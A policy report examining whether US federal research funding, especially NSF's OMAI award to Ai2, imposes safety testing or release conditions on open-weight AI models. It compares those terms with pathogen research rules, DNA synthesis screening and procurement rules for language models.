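The ATOM essay does not discuss how people might misuse an American open model, testing models before release, or when a lab should withhold one. Its security concerns are about Chinese models. It comes closest to discussing the risks of openness in a sentence about the White House's AI Action Plan, which Lambert read to mean that the benefits "far outweigh the current measured risks".

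Because of this omission, an agency could adopt the whole ATOM recommendation without considering misuse. The omission does not show that Lambert or the signatories oppose testing. The essay is a short appeal for investment, and a signatory could support both the appeal and strict tests.

Lambert discussed misuse in his July post on Interconnects, in a passage that does not appear in the August essay. He wrote, "We need new systems to mitigate misuse," and added that control should not be left solely to corporations. He compared restricting AI to a select few with how nuclear weapons are handled, and thought AI was much harder to monitor. In his view, society can become robust to AI only if it designs its systems assuming that AI will be everywhere.

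The goal became more ambitious in the same month. In July Lambert wanted fully open models in 2027 with the abilities of 2025's frontier models. Models two years behind the frontier would probably add little marginal risk. In August he wanted open models that "should be the best models in the world". Those could add much more risk and would need more testing, but the mention of misuse had disappeared.

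Lambert proposed one condition, that funders supply the resources "with the directive to release the models openly". If an agency wrote that directive into an award, it would conflict with a safety test much as a publishing deadline does, unless the agency added an exception.

In *Open Language Models*, slides for a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) later gave "more openness to foster safety" as a reason for building open models. He said he values openness for scientific understanding, which he expects to help safety in the long run. He also described the worry about concentrated power, namely how the public can trust one group to govern the technology safely. He asked the class, among other questions, whether open technology platforms can be controlled.

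In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) argued more bluntly that open source is "safe, secure" and good for economic growth. They feared that Washington might regulate or ban open-source AI, perhaps by accident. Their definition of open source covers any technology that people build and share publicly, which includes both software and AI models. But the security record of open software is only a partial guide to models, because most users want the fix when volunteers repair a flaw in a program, while someone who downloads a model for its dangerous abilities has good reason to keep the old version.

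Lambert's case is strongest against keeping powerful models in a few hands, and testing models before release need not have that effect. A public funder could pay for the test, publish the findings and allow the release in most cases. Hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers would then know what to prepare for. This fits Lambert's view that people should plan defenses on the assumption that AI will be everywhere.

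### Replies from critics

The sharpest exchanges came in July 2026, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and were more about open weights in general than ATOM's plan. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. A ban would have made American replacements much more urgent, since so many researchers and companies were using Qwen and other Chinese models.

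Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, said he had never advocated a ban. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A public funder cannot know whether a strong new model meets that condition unless somebody tests it.

Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, whether or not they publish the weights. An American open model could reduce or increase this risk. Chinese developers could download it and, if it is fully open, study its data and methods too. Lambert answers that the builder of a widely used technology gains attention and soft power. Whether this gain outweighs the help to rivals depends partly on how far ahead the American model is. Chinese open models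 currently lead, so the help would be small.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a future dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape" (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Safety tests on individual models would not address this objection, because it concerns the whole market. Krywko also pointed out that open weights can make business sense. Moonshot ran short of computing power and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines.

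*Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, comes closest to a direct alternative to Lambert's directive. It proposes releasing models in tiers, with openness depending on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". Under the ATOM formula, a lab would publish a finished large model because its funder had said so in advance. CFG's approach would require the lab to show first how much openness was safe, and the lab might give access only to some researchers.

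That requires more than the tests can yet provide. Casper and colleagues write that research on safety tools for open-weight models is still limited. They also note that open weights allow more open research and testing. Some of the work needed to make CFG's approach practical therefore depends on models that labs have already released.

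## The August 2025 award to Ai2 and its terms

NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Ai2 leads the project, which also supports research teams at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire and New Mexico and at the University of Hawaii's Hilo campus. NSF promised "a fully open suite of advanced AI models" trained on scientific data and literature. The models are multimodal, meaning they handle images and other kinds of data as well as text. Their planned first uses include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do.

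NSF's award, number 2413244, runs from August 2025 to July 2030. NSF initially obligated about $18.1 million, or 24 percent of its share. A separate governing agreement, number 2544856, accompanies the award. Usually one agreement in such a pair sets the rules and the other provides the money, so a condition on releasing models could be in either.

NSF's published standard terms do not appear to require Ai2 to evaluate a model's risks before release, and they do not appear to let NSF delay a release. But they give NSF several ways to add such conditions to this project, and NSF may have done so in an unpublished document.

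### A project older than the Action Plan

NSF said the award advanced the priorities of the White House's AI Action Plan. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, said that it "puts the Action Plan to work". The White House had published the plan weeks earlier, but Ai2 had applied for the money long before.

The award comes from NSF's program for mid-scale research infrastructure, which funds projects too large for an ordinary grant and too small to count as a major national facility. NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (2023), call for proposals NSF 23-570, required a letter of intent by May 15, 2023, and a preliminary proposal by June 20. Invited applicants had to submit full proposals by December 18, 2023, about 19 months before the Action Plan. The award number is consistent with that deadline, because NSF's award numbers begin with the fiscal year of the proposal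 and December 2023 fell in fiscal year 2024. NSF had told applicants to expect about two years of review and to plan for a start on April 1, 2025.

NSF posted the call in March 2023, seven months before President Biden's order on AI and 16 months before NTIA's study of open weights. The call covered research infrastructure of every kind, from instruments to software and large data sets. Its lack of any rule on releasing models is therefore weak evidence of what NSF thought of open weights.

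The Action Plan contained no safety condition on funding for open models. If it had, NSF could still have passed that condition on to Ai2, since it could add special conditions until it signed the award.

### What applicants had to show

The call offered cooperative agreements of up to five years for projects costing at least $20 million and less than $100 million. NSF expected to divide $150 million to $200 million among two to five projects, so OMAI's $75 million is 38 to 50 percent of the planned total. The National Science Board, which governs NSF, had to authorize each award.

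Reviewers judged proposals on NSF's two usual criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. NSF also asked them to consider the scientific need, the uniqueness of the infrastructure, the preparatory work, technical readiness, project management, plans for operation and the training of students. None of these criteria deals with possible misuse of the result. A reviewer could have raised misuse under broader impacts, but NSF's guidance on that criterion is about benefits to society.

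Federal law requires NSF to consider a project's effects on natural and historic resources, so applicants invited to submit a full proposal had to complete an environmental checklist, and NSF could ask them for more information. The call had no similar checklist for harm that a published model might cause.

A testing requirement would most likely appear in the project execution plan. Each applicant had to write one covering the project's scope, cost, schedule and management, and to explain how it would identify and reduce foreseeable risks. NSF and the applicant had to agree on a viable plan before NSF made any award, and NSF expected the plan to change as the work went on. The context suggests NSF mainly meant ordinary project risks, such as delays and rising costs. But a team building language models could reasonably include the risk that the finished model gives useful help with a biological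 weapon, and plan to manage that risk by testing the model.

The program's spending rules would probably allow Ai2 to test a finished model's safety before release. The rules exclude scientific research except to validate that the infrastructure works, and such a test resembles checking a new instrument before scientists use it. Ai2 would find it harder to justify spending the money on developing new methods of safety testing. The program also excludes operations and maintenance after the building stage, so Ai2 might need other funding to track how people misuse a model once it is online.

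Ai2 could also be obliged to run any test it promised in its proposal, even if NSF never asked for one. An NSF award consists of the award notice, the budget, the proposal that the notice refers to, the applicable terms and any other NSF document that the notice incorporates. Likewise, if Ai2 proposed to publish all its weights, data and code, it has a duty to do so.

### Nvidia's contribution

Nvidia is supplying computing systems built on its Blackwell Ultra chips, along with its AI Enterprise software. NSF put the contribution at $77 million but did not explain how that figure was calculated.

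Nvidia's share is probably not part of the project budget that NSF approved. NSF prohibited "voluntary committed cost sharing", in which an applicant pledges a specific contribution that the program does not require. Applicants had to describe the resources they and their partners would provide without giving a dollar value. A total project cost of $152 million would also have been well over the program's limit.

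NSF has more control over contributions that form part of an award. NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2024) requires recipients to notify NSF immediately if they may be unable to provide the cost sharing listed in their budget, and NSF can then reduce or end its support. NSF may also reserve the right to transfer ownership of equipment costing $5,000 or more that the recipient bought with award money. If Nvidia's contribution is separate, neither rule covers it, and NSF may have little legal control over the computers that train the models.

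None of the three organizations appears to have published an agreement about Nvidia's contribution, so any terms Nvidia set are unknown. Nvidia might have asked only for public credit, or for a schedule of releases, which could interfere with a safety test just as a publishing deadline in a federal award could. In the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of "large, open models for America's researchers", which suggests that the company, which sells the chips needed to run such models, would favor publication.

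NSF can probably see whatever Ai2 and Nvidia signed. *Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026), which sets out NSF's extra terms for mid-scale projects, gives the agency rights to use and copy certain project records, including vendor agreements and "memoranda with third parties pertaining to the award".

### Which edition of the terms applies

NSF publishes separate general terms for cooperative agreements, which the Grant General Conditions do not cover. The edition of those terms in force when OMAI began applies to agreements made on or after May 19, 2025.

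Each new edition of the general terms also applies to "funding amendments to existing cooperative agreements", the documents through which NSF adds money to a project. If NSF obligated OMAI's second installment in September 2026, that amendment would bring the award under the edition of July 31, 2026, even though Ai2 signed its agreement under the 2025 terms. An amendment in late June or July 2026 would have brought in the edition of June 8. The five-year award will therefore probably be governed by several editions over time.

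The clauses described below follow the wording of the May 2024 edition, which NSF revised in October 2024 and again in May 2025. NSF's *SBIR/STTR Phase II Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2025) suggests that the relevant parts changed little. It applies to small businesses, not to Ai2, but NSF issued it on the same day as Ai2's terms, and it has nearly the same wording on NSF's role, termination, classifiable results and the scope of the biosecurity clause. Its summary of the May 2025 changes lists an updated link, a new name for a clause on off-campus work, and new language on discrimination.

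NSF has also issued several editions of its extra terms for mid-scale projects, including one in force from May 2022 and one for awards from October 2024. The clauses below come from the July 31, 2026 edition, so some may be newer than the award.

The table sorts the main clauses by the four kinds of condition an agency can attach to a model: a duty to publish, a duty to test, a duty to report, and a power to delay release.

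| Clause | What it provides | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Data sharing | NSF expects Ai2 to share data within a reasonable time and encourages it to share software | Publish |
| Public access | Ai2 must make peer-reviewed papers available within 12 months of publication | Publish |
| Press releases | Ai2 must send NSF an advance copy | Report |
| Annual report | Ai2 must describe its progress 90 days before each budget period ends | Report |
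| Classifiable results | The lead scientist should promptly tell NSF about results the government may need to restrict | Report |
| Information security | Ai2 must summarize its security program within 90 days of the start | Report |
| Large contracts | Ai2 needs NSF's written approval for contracts above $250,000 | Delay, for purchases only |
| Software development | Ai2 must make its software designs transferable if NSF directs | None of the four |
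| Data rights | NSF may use and copy data needed to run the infrastructure | None of the four |
| Life-science research | Ai2 must manage the risks of covered biological work, and NSF must approve plans for the most dangerous | Test and delay, for pathogens only |

### Duties to publish and report

The data-sharing clause gives Ai2 some reason to publish, but it is weaker than NSF's promise of "fully open" models. NSF expects researchers to share the data they create "within a reasonable time" but only encourages them to share software. A file of weights could count as either, so the general terms alone might not require Ai2 to publish one. Any firm duty to publish probably comes from Ai2's proposal or from a special condition.

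"Within a reasonable time" leaves room for safety testing, so a team that spent six weeks testing a model before uploading it could hardly be in breach. Withholding a dangerous model permanently would be harder to defend under this clause. NSF allows exceptions to protect people's rights, the validity of results, the integrity of collections and the "legitimate interests of investigators", but does not list public safety. If withholding the model changed the project's objectives, Ai2 would also need NSF's written approval, as it would under a grant.

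The award terms give NSF access to a model's publicity before its research. Ai2 must consult the program officer before any significant public relations activity and provide an advance copy of each press release about the work, but it need only give NSF access to each publication "promptly after publication". NSF might therefore learn of a model the day before its launch and receive the technical paper the day after. The press release clause does not require Ai2 to include test results or wait for NSF's approval.

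The information-security summary covers computers and data. Under the mid-scale terms, Ai2 has to describe who is responsible for security, how it assesses risks, what safeguards it uses and how it would report a breach. NSF uses the summary as the basis for a discussion. If the same deadline applied in 2025, the summary was due by late November. Good security could prevent the theft of a model that Ai2 decided to withhold, but it offers no protection once Ai2 publishes the weights.

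NSF's rights to software and data also give it little control over a release. Ai2 must be able to hand over its software designs if NSF directs it to, and NSF may show them to competitors if it reopens the project to bids. The general terms give the government a free license to use copyrighted work from the project, though not to sell copies to the public. Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled. Even if it does, a license to use a model would not let the government stop Ai2 from publishing it.

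NSF's patent terms mention safety as a reason for wider access. NSF can require the owner of an invention made under an award to license it to others if necessary to meet "health or safety needs". The clause suits a drug or medical device that too few people can obtain, but not a dangerous model, where the concern is wide access.

The general terms also require recipients to notify NSF in writing before entering a formal arrangement with foreign collaborators. To partner with a laboratory in Germany, for example, Ai2 would have to explain the partnership's purpose, length and size. Neither Ai2 nor the user would have to notify NSF when someone in Germany downloads the finished model.

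### Does the biosecurity clause cover a language model?

The general terms include a clause on dual use research of concern (DURC), life-science research whose results people could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The clause might seem to apply to OMAI's models because they are meant to help biologists.

NSF applies the clause to research that "potentially falls within the scope of" a 2014 government policy on DURC or a 2017 framework on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The May 2025 terms for small businesses cite the same two documents. The 2014 policy covers work that directly involves one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could have one of seven listed effects, such as making a vaccine less effective. The 2017 framework concerns work on pathogens that scientists have made more contagious or deadlier.

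A language model almost certainly falls outside both, because training one involves no anthrax, even if the training text describes it in detail. The clause therefore does not apply, however much the finished model could help someone grow the bacterium. The word "potentially" extends the policy to experiments that might turn out to meet its tests, but the policy still covers handling pathogens, not publishing software.

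The clause could cover laboratory work connected with OMAI. If a model predicted that a small change would make a listed toxin more stable, and scientists at a partner university made the altered toxin to check, their experiment might well qualify. The general terms require Ai2 to pass the clause on to its partners. The model's weights would still be outside the clause. A safety test could also qualify if evaluators had volunteers use the model's advice to grow a listed pathogen, though evaluators would presumably choose a harmless substitute.

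For the most dangerous biological work, NSF already uses nearly all the controls that a safety condition on models would need. It funds the creation, transfer or use of an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen only if the potential benefits "far outweigh the risks", and it adds special conditions to any such award. The institution must have a standing review committee, and both the committee and NSF must approve a plan for reducing the risks. The institution must also keep records of the reviews for three years after the project ends.

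NSF could adapt these controls for AI models, but the important approval would have to come after training and before the model's release. NSF can judge much of the danger of a biology project before funding it, because the proposal can name the pathogen, but nobody knows exactly what a language model can do until it has been trained and tested.

### The clauses closest to a brake on release

The clause on classifiable results is the term closest to a check on publication. NSF intends its awards for "unclassified, publicly releasable research". The lead scientist should promptly notify the program officer of any concern that a result might contain information the government would want to restrict.

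If a test showed that an OMAI model could give accurate and detailed help with designing a nuclear weapon, the lead scientist would have good reason to call NSF. But the clause does not require anyone to test for such abilities, and a team that does not test its models may never have a concern to report. The clause also does not require Ai2 to wait for an answer before publishing. To work as a release condition, it would need to require Ai2 to test its models and, after reporting a concern, to wait before releasing them.

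The need for NSF to approve large contracts could indirectly delay a project. The mid-scale terms treat contracts clearly identified in the original budget as approved unless NSF withholds approval. For other contracts above $250,000, Ai2 must send NSF the proposed agreement, a description of what it is buying, an analysis of the price and an explanation of how it chose the vendor. NSF checks whether the costs and activities comply with federal rules and the award.

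Ai2 might need this approval to rent computers for an unbudgeted training run or to hire outside safety testers. For example, it could need NSF's written permission before signing a $300,000 contract with an evaluation company to test whether a model would help with biological weapons, though it would not need permission to publish the model without the test.

### Leverage that NSF has not visibly used

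NSF could attach a condition to its remaining money. After the first installment, it has about $56.9 million of its $75 million left to obligate, or roughly $14 million a year if spread evenly over four years. Under the general terms, NSF normally pays each installment without a formal request once the program officer has accepted the annual report. Payment also depends on available funds, satisfactory progress and the "fulfillment of any special conditions". If NSF had made testing a special condition, it could refuse the next installment to a team that published an untested model.

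NSF makes funding decisions about once a year, but Ai2 can publish a model on any day, which weakens this method. If Ai2 uploaded a model two months after receiving an installment, NSF might not make its next funding decision for another ten months. The threat of losing funding would work best if Ai2 knew the condition in advance and planned its releases around it.

NSF could also use the funding amendments to introduce a testing rule without negotiating separately with Ai2. If it added the rule to the general terms for all cooperative agreements, the rule would apply to OMAI from its next installment. NSF would have to limit the rule to projects that publish capable AI models, since most recipients have no such models to test.

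The May 2025 terms for small businesses show how much NSF can add to a standard agreement. By accepting an award, recipients certify that they will not run diversity programs that violate federal anti-discrimination laws or take part in a prohibited boycott of Israel. If they break these rules, NSF may end the award and recover all the money. A similar penalty for publishing an untested model would deter recipients much more than losing one installment.

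NSF's "substantial involvement" in the project helps the agency learn what Ai2 is doing. NSF staff can visit at any reasonable time to review the project's accomplishments, and federal rules give the agency access to Ai2's relevant records and staff. A program officer could ask to see the results of tests that Ai2 had already run, but could not order an expensive new test under the standard terms.

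To require a test, NSF would need a special condition in the award notice. The call for proposals allows one, because NSF listed the project-specific terms as "TBD" and left the program officer to set them according to the complexity of the award. NSF could also add a condition later by amending the agreement, most easily when it was adding money.

A testing condition need not disrupt the project's budget, because the mid-scale terms let a project hold contingency money for known risks. If Ai2's execution plan listed a failed safety test as such a risk, Ai2 could probably use that money to retrain the model or pay staff during a delay. If the delay was likely to push the project past July 2030, Ai2 would have to ask NSF for an extension, because recipients of cooperative agreements cannot extend their own awards.

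NSF's strongest formal power is to suspend or end the award. NSF normally gives the recipient a chance to correct a problem first, but it can suspend an award immediately if it considers this reasonable to protect the government's interests. It could try an immediate suspension if it learned that Ai2 was about to publish a dangerous model, but Ai2 could still upload the model and might still have Nvidia's computers and money from other sources.

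### The August 2025 order on grantmaking

President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, on August 7, 2025, the same month that OMAI began. The order tells agencies to have senior appointees review new funding announcements and discretionary awards. The appointees must check that each award fits the agency's priorities and the national interest. The order also directs OMB to revise the government-wide rules so that agencies can terminate discretionary awards "for convenience", meaning without showing that the recipient did anything wrong. The OMB rule that Congress has temporarily blocked would put much of this into effect.

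The order also directs agencies to tighten control over payments. Recipients usually draw money from an award as they need it, but future agreements would require them to get permission and give a specific explanation each time they draw funds for a project. For a model builder, this could turn a yearly funding decision into a series of smaller ones. An agency could withhold the money for a final training run until it had seen tests of an earlier version.

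An official could cite the order to support a safety condition, because it says that discretionary awards should not fund initiatives that compromise public safety. But the order does not mention testing AI models, and it gives more power to appointees whose priorities include spreading American open models. An appointee reviewing an award under the order could remove a testing requirement that seemed likely to slow a release. NSF has not disclosed whether an appointee reviewed OMAI under the order.

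### What the unpublished documents could contain

Neither NSF nor Ai2 appears to have published OMAI's award notice or its project execution plan. The public terms don't rule out a special condition in the notice, or a commitment in the plan, that requires Ai2 to test each model or wait for NSF's approval.

The available evidence suggests a strict condition is unlikely. The call for proposals contained no questions about misuse, and neither set of standard terms appears to require a model test. NSF's announcement describes the models' openness and scientific uses without mentioning safety evaluations. That omission is fairly weak evidence, though, because agencies seldom list award conditions in a press release. NSF and Ai2 could easily agree on a modest commitment, such as a line in the execution plan about checking models before release, and there would be no public record of it.

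Anyone can ask NSF for the award notice and the execution plan under the Freedom of Information Act. Before releasing them, NSF could remove confidential business information, which might include details of Nvidia's contribution. It would have less reason to remove a requirement to test a model that the public will be able to download.

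## Safety conditions attached to other federal money in 2025 and 2026

Federal research money already comes with many conditions. In May 2025, NSF (2025) published a list of the national requirements its recipients accept. Scientists who experiment on people or animals must follow rules for protecting them. Some recipients must carry flood insurance, use American-flagged ships or avoid certain foreign drones. The list also has entries on seat belts and texting while driving, but none on AI models, though NSF notes that it may not be complete for every award.

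Two of these conditions put part of a project on hold. If a project might damage the environment, the recipient agrees not to break ground until NSF confirms in writing that the environmental review is finished. The other condition protects people who take part in studies. According to NSF's *Other Post Award Requirements and Considerations*, a laboratory can win an award before it knows exactly how it will use human subjects, but its ethics board then bars it from even recruiting volunteers until the board gives full approval.

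NSF could put the release of an open-weight model on hold in much the same way. Both existing holds are based on laws or regulations written for that purpose, but for model weights, NSF would probably have to rely on its general power to set award terms.

### Pathogen research under the 2024 policy

The closest comparison is research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which combined the rules on dual use research of concern with those on pathogens that scientists have altered in ways that could start a pandemic.

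Research counted as dual use research of concern (DURC) if it met three tests. It had to involve a listed pathogen or toxin. Experts had to expect it to lead to one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. The institution or the agency had to judge that someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. The list of pathogens and toxins covered everything already regulated as a "select agent", every pathogen in the highest federal risk group and most of those in the next highest. A second, stricter category covered work likely to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

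The lead scientist made the first assessment. If the agency favored the proposal on scientific merit, a committee at the scientist's institution checked that assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency then reviewed the plan. For the stricter category, so did a panel from the wider department, whose members could not report to the head of the office funding the work. Agencies were supposed to finish within 90 days where practicable. The experiments could not begin until the agency approved the plan, and a laboratory that got covered results during a project had to stop and report them.

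An agency could suspend, limit or end the funding of anyone who broke these rules. The rule-breaker's institution could also lose funding for its other life-science research, so universities had good reason to watch their scientists.

OSTP's policy also encouraged institutions to review computational research that might produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pathogen or a new toxin. Reviewers would ask whether the work should go ahead and, if so, how to share the results and datasets responsibly. That comes close to a release condition, but it was voluntary and carried no penalty. It also suited specialized design tools better than general language models, because a chatbot that helps someone troubleshoot an experiment can be dangerous without designing anything.

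### The May 2025 order and its replacement policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) criticized the 2024 policy for relying on scientists to report themselves.

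The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after it was due. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and that could have serious consequences for society. Agencies may fund a borderline project only after a single government-wide panel has reviewed it to make sure it stays outside the ban.

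Scientists still make the first assessment, but the checks on them are stronger. They must attest to their assessment in writing, and an official at their institution must certify the application. Each year the panel may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work was not covered. A scientist whose experiment turns out to fall under the ban must stop it at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

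The penalties are also much heavier. Violators can lose their current funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Recipients must agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government, and including it makes a false certification easier to take to court.

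Penalties like these would suit open-weight models fairly well, because a five-year ban or a lawsuit for falsely claiming to have tested a model could still hurt a laboratory after it released the weights.

As of early December 2026, the policy is only partly in operation. The deadlines for setting up the panel and issuing guidance to institutions fell in October and November, and agencies have until January 2027 to write the new requirements into their awards. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system exist. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that affected projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. NSF will also have to rewrite its biosecurity clause, because the new policy replaces both documents the clause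 cites.

### Why computer models fall outside the biology policy

The 2026 policy applies to a proposal to create or modify a dangerous agent, even if the design came from a computer. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including building models or using them to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. For example, the policy would not stop a federally funded laboratory from training a model that can propose changes to make a flu virus spread faster, or from publishing the model's weights. It would apply once someone asked for federal money to make the virus.

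The lack of a safety condition for models used in biology seems deliberate. The drafters considered computational work and left it outside the ban. They also dropped the 2024 passage that encouraged institutions to review such models. Instead, OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasted this monitoring with an outright funding ban. Monitoring may lead to rules later, but it does not require laboratories to test anything now.

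There is a sensible argument for regulating the laboratory step, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that somebody has to make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works, and many may not. Regulating this step also leaves researchers free to use the same models to develop drugs.

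The argument is weaker for models with open weights. Someone who downloads such a model and works with private money does not have to pass the later checks that apply to a federally funded biologist, so the government may have no award through which to stop the dangerous step. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight.

Under the exception for entities of concern, an agency may not fund a computational biology project that involves a listed foreign institution. But if an American laboratory builds the same model alone and publishes it, the listed institution can download it.

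### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A second checkpoint comes when someone orders DNA. Companies make DNA to order, so a person who wants to build a virus from a published or AI-generated sequence may have to buy the pieces from them. Screening means checking that the sequence contains no dangerous genes and that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

This condition took about 14 years to develop. The government first published screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order on AI then turned it into a funding requirement. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), agencies were to require recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the guidance. For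 AI models, the 2023 order relied on reports from companies instead of conditions on research funding.

The May 2025 order interrupted this plan too. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that the order told OSTP to add ways to enforce the 2024 framework. Two months later, the AI Action Plan called for all institutions receiving federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and for enforcement that did not depend on voluntary attestation.

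The White House issued its new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the May 2025 order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA and RNA or benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the lab. A supplier has to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will write the standards and try to get dangerous orders past the screening tools. The penalties match those for pathogen research, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

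This is the clearest recent case of the federal government making a voluntary safety practice a condition of research funding. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the duties apply to suppliers and their customers, "not necessarily" to the developers of AI models. It also cites a warning from the standards institute that current tools might fail to detect dangerous sequences designed by AI.

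The DNA screening rule does not cover privately funded laboratories either. NTI says suppliers who serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and it wants Congress to extend the rule to the whole market. A testing condition on publicly funded models would have the same weakness, since it would not bind Amazon or Moonshot AI. The government still went ahead with DNA screening because a partial rule covers many orders and gives suppliers a standard to follow.

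### Language models the government buys

The administration has also attached conditions to AI models themselves, though for a different purpose. On July 23, 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model should be "truth-seeking," which means it answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. It should also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

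Under the order, new contracts for language models must require the vendor to follow the principles. If the vendor does not, and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of shutting the system down. Agencies were to add similar terms to existing contracts where practicable. The order left the details to OMB, which issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

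The order allows vendors to show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions, specifications or evaluation results, and tells OMB to avoid requiring them to disclose weights. An agency that funds an open model could ask for similar evidence about biological or cyber risks. Providing it would take little extra work if the developer had already run the tests.

This order makes it hard to argue that the behavior of language models is too new or too vague a subject for officials to set conditions on, because "ideological neutrality" is at least as hard to measure as whether a model helps people make a known toxin. But the order covers purchases, where the government is a customer and can reject a product. It does not apply to a model that NSF funds for scientists to use, or stop a vendor from selling or publishing a rejected model elsewhere.

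### Federal money and state AI laws

The same administration and its allies in Congress have tried to use federal money to discourage states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. Senators then proposed tying a version of it to federal broadband money, so that states would have to hold off on regulation to get the money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

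President Trump revived the idea in an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered "onerous" and, as far as federal law allowed, to deny states with those laws the money left in the $42 billion broadband program after states had paid to build their networks. Other agencies had to check whether they could attach a similar condition to their discretionary grants. A state might have to promise not to pass such a law, or not to enforce an existing one while receiving the grant.

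Conditions like these have legal limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but it expected such conditions to be clear and related to the program's purpose. States can argue that a law on AI has little to do with laying cable. If an award pays for a model, a requirement to test that model would be much easier to connect to the program.

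Private recipients have some protection as well. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups funded to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule applied to their speech outside the funded program. Courts have not settled whether publishing weights counts as speech. If it does, NSF could more easily defend requiring Ai2 to test the models built under OMAI than requiring it to test everything it publishes.

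### An ethics review before the money arrives

Stanford University has tried a lighter condition on AI research. Its Ethics and Society Review covers grants from the university's own AI institute, not federal grants. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described its first year in a 2021 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They set it up because ethics boards normally consider a study's participants but ignore people its results might later harm.

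Applicants write a short statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce those risks. A panel of professors from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes, sometimes over several rounds. Applicants do not get their money until they complete the process.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, dual use and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterward, 58 percent of the researchers who responded felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all who responded were willing to go through it again.

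These figures are encouraging but imprecise. Few researchers answered, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 37 to 77 percent. The researchers were also judging their own behavior, and some may have wanted to please a program that might fund them again. They could have answered that the review influenced them whether they added one sentence about misuse or abandoned a dangerous dataset. The survey cannot show whether any project became safer, because it had no comparison group and nobody measured the finished work.

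Stanford's experience suggests that a funder can withhold money until an ethics review is complete without driving applicants away. The review requires few resources and could catch a plan to train on hazardous data while the plan is still easy to change. But it happens before the research begins, so it cannot replace a test of the trained model.

### How far the comparison with pathogens holds

An agency that wanted to copy the pathogen rules for AI would first need to decide which models to cover. Under the 2024 policy, a biologist could look up a virus on a list. Federal grant rules have no such list of dangerous models, and one would be hard to write because a general-purpose model can help with thousands of tasks and its developer doesn't know all of them.

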